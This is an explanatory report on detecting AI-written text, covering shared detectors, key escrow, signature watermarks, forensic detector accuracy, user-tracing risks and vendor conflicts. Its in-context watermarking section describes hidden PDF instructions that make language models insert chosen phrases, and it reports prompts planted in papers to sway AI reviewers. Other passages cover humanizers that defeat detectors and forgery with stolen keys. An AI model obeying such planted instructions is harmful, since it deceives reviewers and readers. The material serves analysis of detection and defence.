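In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) measured how false positives accumulate across forensic detectors. They trained one detector for each of 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and set each to flag 1% of human-written scientific abstracts. At least one detector flagged 11.9% of the abstracts. Independent errors would have produced a rate of about 21%, so some of the detectors' errors overlapped. Errors from watermark detectors with separate keys would probably overlap less.

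Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of passages will together wrongly flag about 1%. A stricter threshold for each detector would fix this, but by the earlier estimate for textGrain, it would also cut the detection rate for 200-token passages from 80% to about 53%. Whoever sets the thresholds for a shared service therefore has to accept either more false accusations or more missed marks, and that should probably be somebody other than the developers.

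The service would also send every suspicious essay to every participating company, so a school that already worries about sharing students' work with one AI developer would have more reason to worry.

### Keys deposited with a regulator

If developers gave copies of their keys and detectors to a regulator or another trusted body, that body could check text without telling the developers. This would allow unannounced tests like the re-checks in Gujarat, and the essays would go to one public body instead of ten companies. Under a narrow version of this in the EU Code, a company that withdraws a detector without replacing it must hand it to the authorities. No such depository is known to exist for watermarks in current use. A depository would need secure computers, technical staff and an update whenever a developer changed its method.

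The main danger is that a key could be stolen, because today's text watermarks use the same key to detect a mark and to make it. A thief could then put the mark on any text. If one body held 20 developers' keys, a single break-in could let somebody forge all 20 marks. Issuing new keys wouldn't make the marks on older text reliable again, because nobody could tell a genuine old mark from one made with the stolen key.

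The body could split each key between several organisations so that none could use it alone. A thief would then have to break into more than one organisation, but every check would need the organisations to cooperate. This could slow checks down, and a detector too slow for a newspaper's deadline or a school's marking period would lose much of its value.

### Signatures hidden in the words

Cryptographers can let people check a mark without letting them forge it by using one key to make the mark and another to check it. The developer generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the message. The public key does not practically help anyone make a new signature.

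A simple publicly verifiable watermark would hide such a signature in the text as follows:

1. The developer publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret.
2. The model writes an opening passage in the usual way.
3. Software signs that passage with the private key. The signature is a long string of zeros and ones.
4. The model drafts the next few words, and a public formula turns them into a 0 or a 1. If the result matches the first digit of the signature, the words stay. If not, the model drafts them again. It then does the same for each remaining digit.
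5. A reader's software applies the formula to the finished text, recovers the signature, and uses the public key to check it against the opening passage.

A reader could do the last step on a laptop, without sending the essay to anyone or trusting the developer's answer. An unmarked text would almost never contain a valid signature by chance, so this design nearly removes one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for restricting its detector.

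*Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (2024) describes an algorithm that hides signature digits by redrafting in this way, but only detectors chosen by the developer can check the signature. A developer might choose a regulator, an examination board and a news agency. Each would check text with its own secret key, without needing the developer's signing key. The developer would still decide who could check, which it could not do if the key were fully public.

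Both designs roughly double the work of writing the part of the text that carries the signature, because each draft has an even chance of producing the right digit and the model therefore needs two drafts per digit on average. A common type of signature has 512 digits, and at four tokens per digit it would fill about 2,050 tokens, or 1,500 words. The EU Code's marking duty starts at 200 tokens, so it covers texts too short to hold such a signature. Where the wording is almost fixed, as in "Principia Mathematica", the model keeps producing the same words when it redrafts and may never get the right digit.

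Editing is an even bigger problem. A statistical watermark weakens as a user changes words, whereas a single wrong digit invalidates a signature. Extra digits can correct some errors but require an even longer text. The method therefore produces almost no false positives but would miss most short or edited essays, which is the other problem OpenAI cites.

The protection against forgery is also limited, because in the simple version the signature covers only the opening passage. A forger could keep that passage and write something defamatory after it, choosing words that give the same digits. Signing more of the text would prevent this, but then changing any signed word would invalidate the signature.

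### Instructions hidden in a document

A teacher or conference organiser can also watermark a chatbot's output without the developer's help. With in-context watermarking, they hide an instruction in a document that the user is likely to give to a chatbot. The chatbot follows the instruction and puts a chosen signal in its answer, which the teacher or organiser then looks for.

ICML, a large machine learning conference, tried this on its own reviewers in 2026. Some had agreed to use no AI at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes the method. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. The pair of phrases served as the key, which only the organisers held.

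The conference found 795 violations, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 reviewers who had accepted the ban. A person checked every flagged review. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers, who had been reviewing in return for having their own work considered.

This method protects reviewers unusually well against false accusations because the phrases are chosen at random. A reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot is therefore at no extra risk. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* and tested several signals, including a five-word opening chosen from 1,200 possibilities, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". An honest reviewer would match the chosen opening by chance at most once in 1,200 times, so 10,000 honest reviews could still produce about eight false matches. ICML's dictionary gives more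 than 14 billion possible pairs, and the organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at one in 10,000.

The method misses far more machine-written reviews than it wrongly flags human-written ones. In experiments by Rao and colleagues on models from 2025 or earlier, a made-up citation appeared in 98.6% of machine-written reviews on average, and over 94% of marked reviews kept their signal after another model reworded them. Before the 2026 conference, the organisers found that most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Reviewers could also remove the phrases, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

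*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey after the conference in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model. The 506 reviewers who were caught would be 22.5% of a group of about 2,250. ICML had more than 17,000 reviewers under its two policies, so unless the group under the ban was very small, the check missed many users. But the survey counted any use, including asking a chatbot questions without using its words in the review, and the people who answered may not have been typical.

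Preparing files with hidden instructions takes little work, though ICML then had to find new reviewers for some papers. The method works only if the user gives the model the whole document, and a student can avoid it by retyping an essay question in a few seconds. A blind student's screen reader might also read the hidden instruction aloud.

Developers also keep some influence, because the watermark works only if the chatbot follows the hidden instruction. Liu and colleagues regard the developer as neutral, since its model simply follows the instruction in the document. But attackers use hidden instructions too. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that prompts aimed at AI reviewers have turned up in published papers. Training a model to ignore such prompts makes it safer, but it also disables the organiser's watermark unless the developer adds an exception.

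### How accurate forensic detectors have become

Forensic detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero work without a key or a chatbot that follows instructions. They have improved a great deal since 2023, when OpenAI's classifier mislabelled 9% of human texts as AI-written in OpenAI's test. Three independent tests from 2026 give comparable figures.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, used 495 passages that 99 authors had written before ChatGPT. It also had three leading models write passages, some from a simple prompt and some in the style of one of those authors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model rewrite published abstracts or write new ones from the full article. They then ran the text through a "humanizer", a program that disguises machine text. Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, on abstracts that 23 model versions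 had rewritten.

| Test | Human text wrongly flagged | Machine text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, simple prompts | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0%, Originality.ai 4% | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 1%, Originality.ai under 1% |
| Epoch AI, model imitates an author's style | Same human passages | Pangram 10%, GPTZero 11%, Originality.ai 18% |
| Karr and colleagues, new abstracts written from 2013–15 articles | Pangram 0%, GPTZero 0% | Pangram 3%, GPTZero 16% |
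| Karr and colleagues, all machine versions of 2013–15 abstracts after the humanizer | Not applicable | Pangram 99%, GPTZero 96% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, rewritten abstracts | Pangram 0.02% | Pangram 6.5% to 79.8%, depending on the model |

The low false positive rates weaken the case for relying on the developer. Pangram wrongly flagged one of Nakajima and Mizuno's 5,000 human abstracts, and the true rate for such texts is very probably below 0.11%. OpenAI's target false positive rate for textGrain is 1%. A school that wants to catch students who paste in an unedited answer may do at least as well with a good forensic detector as with the watermark, although it won't learn which company's model wrote the essay.

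These rates come from professional writing, most of it scientific, and may not hold for teenagers or people writing in a second language. They also come from old texts, because only those are certain to be human-written. When Karr and colleagues tested abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero flagged 9%. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry abstracts. Some of the abstracts were probably written with AI, so it is unknown how many flags were wrong.

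The main weakness of these detectors is that they can miss text from new models. Nakajima and Mizuno's own detectors typically caught 99.9% of a model's rewrites when trained on that model's text. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of the rewrites by a newer one, Muse-Glimmer. Pangram missed four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but only 6.5% of GPT-5's. A watermark doesn't have this problem, since the developer can use the same key for each new model. Developers could reduce the problem for other detectors by giving detection companies samples of a new model's text before the model's release.

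Studies have reached different results on whether humanizers can defeat Pangram, but they tested different products. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that Pangram still caught most text disguised with StealthGPT, while in the 2026 study by Karr and colleagues, Undetectable AI defeated it almost completely. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the disguised abstracts still made sense, and a teacher would notice nonsense even if the detector missed it.

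Karr and colleagues also argue that detectors flag writers who use a model for honest help more often than those determined to cheat. Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts after the model had revised them, far more than it flagged after the humanizer. But the revisions may have gone beyond a grammar check, because the instructions asked for better prose that sounded more human. A watermark would have much the same problem if a model had thoroughly reworded an honest writer's text.

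Schools can also cause errors by how they interpret a detector's result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely labelled human-written essays "AI". Counting GPTZero's "mixed" labels as well and accepting its less confident verdicts raised its false positive rate about tenfold. Applicants submit several essays, so each applicant's risk of a false positive is higher than the rate per essay.

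Price is rarely an obstacle. According to The Decoder, Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's cost at about 2.3 cents for each machine text it correctly identified, roughly a third of GPTZero's. Conferences already act on Pangram's results. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, used it in 2026 to reject 178 submissions to one track, 18.4% of the total. The error rates from Epoch AI and from Nakajima and Mizuno are for version 3.3.2, which customers can no longer use because Pangram retired it on 30 September.

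### What wider access could reveal about users

Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, object that a watermark can identify people as well as machines. If a developer gives each account its own key, someone with all the keys and a list of their owners could trace an anonymous post to an account by testing it against each key. Aremu and colleagues tried this with 12 kinds of watermark, nine of them for text, and up to 16 accounts, and identified the right account for at least 96% of outputs.

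Developers can already look up users in their logs, but those logs stay inside the company. A watermark travels with the text, so a police force that received the keys for one fraud inquiry could keep using them to follow the same accounts' anonymous writing for years.

Outsiders without any keys can sometimes identify accounts too. In a test of one text watermark, Aremu and colleagues trained a classifier on texts from 16 known accounts. With 100 texts per account, it did little better than guessing. It picked the right account 73% of the time when it had 4,000 texts per account, but few people publish that much under their own name.

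Searching for one person's writing in a large collection would also produce many false matches. In a separate test, the classifier identified all 100 texts by a chosen account but wrongly attributed 3.2% of the other texts to that account. If the account had written 100 of 100,000 posts, the classifier would flag about 3,300 posts, and only 3% of them would be the account's own.

When all the accounts shared one key, outsiders' accuracy fell to nearly chance. The objection is therefore much stronger against giving an authority separate keys for each user than against letting a teacher run a yes-or-no check with a shared key, where it is weak. Anthropic promises that nobody can trace Claude's watermark to a user, and a shared key would make that true. An auditor could test the promise by collecting text from many accounts and checking whether a classifier can tell their marks apart. If it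 could, that would be a serious warning, though a failure wouldn't prove that there was only one key.

### Testers and vendors with their own interests

Moving detection away from the developer replaces one conflict of interest with others. Detection companies earn money when schools and publishers suspect people of using AI, so they have little reason to calm those suspicions. They also measure their own accuracy. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, Jabarian says vendors advertise 99% success and that buyers can't check the figure without running a benchmark. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* says many detectors "falsely advertise their accuracy" and also promotes Pangram's own detector.

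A vendor's interests may also affect which errors its detector makes. A false accusation can end up in the newspapers, but a school never learns which essays the detector missed. The vendor therefore has a commercial reason to avoid false flags, even if its detector then misses more machine-written text. Pangram's results on rewritten abstracts fit this pattern, although a vendor that cared only about fairness to students might choose the same threshold.

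Independent testers can also depend on vendors. Karr and colleagues, for example, thank Pangram for the use of its software interface. Their findings were unflattering, so there is no sign that the access influenced them, but a vendor could refuse access to future critics.

As more of Google's competitors rely on SynthID for images and other media, it becomes harder for any of them to reject Google's terms. This risk is smaller for text, because Anthropic runs its own version of SynthID-Text and doesn't need Google's permission to watermark text or detect the watermark.

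Regulators could limit these conflicts by having one organisation supply the detector and another test it. A common fund could pay the tester, as in the Gujarat trial.
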